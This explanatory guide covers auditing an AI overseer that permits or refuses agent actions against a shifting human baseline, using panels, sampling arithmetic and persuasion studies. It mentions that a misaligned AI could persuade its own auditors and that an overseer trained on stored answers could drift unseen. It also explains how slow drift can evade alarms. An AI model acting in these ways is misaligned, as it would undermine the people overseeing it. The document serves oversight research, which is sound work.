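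To test whether the human standard has moved, the auditor asks a new panel from the same population to judge the old items. The new panel should get the same information, rules and answer options as the original panel, and shouldn't see the original panel's answers or the overseer's verdicts. The auditor then has four sets of answers: the original panel's, the new panel's, the overseer's snapshot and the overseer's current verdicts.

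The table shows some possible results for the 200 contested items in the invented audit. The numbers are the percentage of "permit" answers.

| What changed | Old panel | Fresh panel | Snapshot | Current overseer | Current overseer minus fresh panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the overseer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Only people | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 | −10 |
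| Both, in opposite directions | 50 | 45 | 50 | 55 | +10 |
| Both, in the same direction | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 |

If only the overseer has changed, the auditor should look for a cause in its model, instructions or settings. If only people have changed, the overseer is still applying the old standard. An audit against the old baseline would find no problem, even though the overseer refuses many actions that people would now permit. If both have moved in opposite directions, the final gap is the same as when only the overseer has moved, but correcting the overseer alone would leave half the gap.

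The last row has the same final gap as the first, so comparing current verdicts with current opinion can't distinguish a shared shift from no change. The auditor should also check whether people and the overseer have shifted on the same items. If people have become more lenient about deleting files and the overseer has become more lenient about sending data, their totals could match by coincidence.

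Suppose 50 people each judged 20 of the contested items in the first round, giving five answers per item, and 50 new people do the same now. If individuals' permit rates have a standard deviation of ten points, as in earlier examples, the difference between the panels has a standard error of about three points, so a ten-point shift would be clear but a one-point shift would not. The auditor would need about 3,500 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift at the usual 5% level. If the original 50 people instead return to their own items and change 24% of their answers at random, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. The auditor should compare total permits in these tests, because raw distances between small panels exaggerate change.

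*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use fewer human labels. LLM judges score every item, and the method uses those scores and earlier human answers to send people the items they are likely to disagree on, then corrects for the uneven selection. The auditor can stop once the estimate is precise enough. On votes between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. It assumes that human opinion stays fixed while labels are collected, so it suits a single round that takes a few weeks but shouldn't be used to pool answers from different years.

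### Changed facts, instructions and raters

A fresh panel may answer differently from the old one because people are applying the same standards to different facts. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, and the company has started backing up every folder automatically since the first round. More people will permit the deletion because they know it is reversible. The auditor can test this explanation by telling a random half of the panel to assume that no backup exists. If that half answers as the old panel did, the backups explain the shift. Newer training data or a web search might also give the overseer information about a change like this, so new facts can shift its answers and people's together.

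The auditor can test instructions the same way. If the rules have changed since the first round, half of the panel should use the old ones. If 60% of answers are "permit" under the new rules, compared with 51% under the old rules and 50% in the original round, nearly all of the shift comes from the rules, and the new baseline should use the new rules. With 25 people in each half, the difference between halves has a standard error of about four points, so this test works only for fairly large effects. The auditor should also run the current overseer under both sets of rules.

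A different mix of raters can also look like a change of standard. Suppose that security engineers made up 20% of the old panel and permitted 30% of the contested actions, while everyone else permitted 55%, for an overall rate of 50%. A new panel without engineers would permit 55% even if nobody's views had changed. If the auditor recorded each rater's occupation, they can compare each group separately. Returning raters offer another check, but they may not be typical, so the panel should also include new people.

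### When people and the overseer move together

If none of these explanations accounts for a shift that the fresh panel and the overseer share, people may have learned something. For example, after a year of working with coding agents, they may know which requests are harmless, and a newer overseer may have learned the same from recent text. Alternatively, AI may have influenced people, perhaps through thousands of explanations of why an agent's request is safe. People may also have influenced the overseer, if its developers trained it on recent human feedback. Or some raters may have asked a chatbot for the answers, which supervised sessions would rule out.

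*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this standard, a change of view isn't corrupt just because the argument came from an AI. But the permit rate can't show how people came to change their minds.

### How far can AI move people?

AI can change people's views a great deal in one conversation, but most of the effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy issues. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who had prepared and could earn bonuses. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinion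 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated their views again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it.

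Subtle influence during ordinary use appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not shown up in the real world.

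So if a fresh panel permits ten points more than the old one, a few months of occasional, covert persuasion probably didn't cause the change. But AI influence is still possible. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on people with opposite views would partly cancel out in the average. AI systems that all leaned towards permission would push everyone in the same direction. Someone who approves agents' requests for a living might read arguments for permission every day, while the economic policy may have come up only rarely. Each new argument could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. None of these experiments measured how people judge an agent's actions after years of exposure.

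People may also argue back less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which all participants talked to an LLM, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it. The topics were everyday ones, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening.

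Influence may lower people's confidence before it changes their answers. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident. If something similar happened to a panel, more people might say they would also accept the opposite answer, even while the share choosing "permit" stayed the same. An auditor who collects response sets could see this change.

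### Separating learning from corruption

One approach is to compare raters who use AI a lot with raters who hardly use it. Suppose heavy users' permit rate has risen from 50% to 62% since the first round, while light users' has risen from 50% to 52%. That pattern would suggest that using AI is related to the change. But it wouldn't show corruption, because heavy users have also seen more of what agents do and may have learned which actions are safe. The two groups probably differ in age and occupation as well. If both groups had moved equally, direct influence would be less likely, although light users also hear arguments from colleagues and the news that originated with an AI.

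The auditor could get stronger evidence from an experiment that pays a random half of the raters to avoid AI for several months before they judge the items again. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that most of the effect of one conversation would fade in that time, while practical knowledge should last longer. If the shift disappeared in the group that avoided AI, it would look more like temporary persuasion than learning. The experiment would not detect any influence that had become a settled belief, and people who use AI at work might be unable to take part.

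Warnings are a safeguard that is easier to put in place. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning about AI's persuasive power made people harder to persuade, in two studies with 3,208 participants. Such a warning could help raters who talk to an AI while they work. It is less likely to undo months of earlier influence, and it might make people resist good arguments too.

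The auditor can also examine the reasons each panel recorded. If the old panel wrote "it may hold the user's own files" and the fresh one writes "the company now keeps backups", the auditor can check whether the backups exist. A reason like "the agent is usually right" suggests that people are deferring to the AI instead of judging the action. Reasons that closely match the overseer's own explanations deserve scrutiny, although both may simply be correct. But people can sincerely give a false reason, or make one up afterwards to justify an intuition, so the auditor can't take reasons at face value.

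Correcting false claims is a more direct test. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) had an AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, so the size of a change doesn't show whether people have become better informed. But a later correction reversed the increase in false belief. An auditor could therefore check the factual claims in the fresh panel's reasons, correct the false ones, and ask the raters to judge the items again. If the permit rate falls back to 50%, the shift depended on false information.

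If the shift persists, the auditor could show the old and new reasons to another group without saying which are which. Both sets should have the same number of reasons, because the number of claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasiveness in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If light and heavy AI users both find the new reasons better, learning becomes the more plausible explanation.

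Some shifts will still be ambiguous, especially those that concern values more than facts. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should then follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones or neither. Comparing distributions cannot answer that, so the people responsible for the overseer's rules have to decide, and they should record their reasons before anyone adjusts the overseer or the baseline.

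### How renewal can hide slow drift

A baseline sometimes needs to be renewed because its items refer to outdated software or its answers reflect outdated rules. But if each renewal replaces the old record, small changes can add up without ever triggering an alarm.

Suppose an overseer's permit rate on contested items rises by two percentage points every quarter, and the auditor investigates any change of more than five points. If the auditor takes a new snapshot every quarter, each audit shows a two-point change, and after three years the rate has risen by 24 points without an investigation. An auditor who had kept the original snapshot would have seen a six-point change after three quarters.

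Renewing the human baseline doesn't solve this if people adapt to the overseer. Suppose the overseer moves two points each quarter and people then close half the gap between them. The gap stays below four points before people adjust and settles at about two points afterwards. After three years, the overseer has moved 24 points and people have moved 22, yet every comparison with a fresh panel looks acceptable. The persuasion experiments aren't evidence that people would adapt this quickly, but slower adaptation could hide slower drift in the same way.

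Frequent renewal also discards evidence that is still building up. Li's anchor alarm typically needed about 500 items to detect the new Gemini version. A team that took a new snapshot every 400 items would usually have accepted the new judge's scores as normal before the alarm went off.

The auditor should therefore add each new round to the record and keep the old ones. Every audit can then compare the current overseer with both the original and the latest snapshot, and the newest panel with the first. The total change and the change since the last audit should each have a limit. A sudden fault will show in the comparison with the last audit, and slow drift in the comparison with the original.

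The auditor needs to keep some of the original items in use for as long as they make sense. If the auditor replaces all the items every quarter, the first set can be compared with the latest only through a chain of comparisons between consecutive sets, each with its own error. If each link has an independent standard error of three points, a chain of 12 has a standard error of about ten points, so even a change of 15 points over three years could be chance. Keeping about 100 of the original items throughout allows a direct comparison. The overseer's developers shouldn't train or adjust it on those items, or it may learn the stored answers while drifting on everything else.
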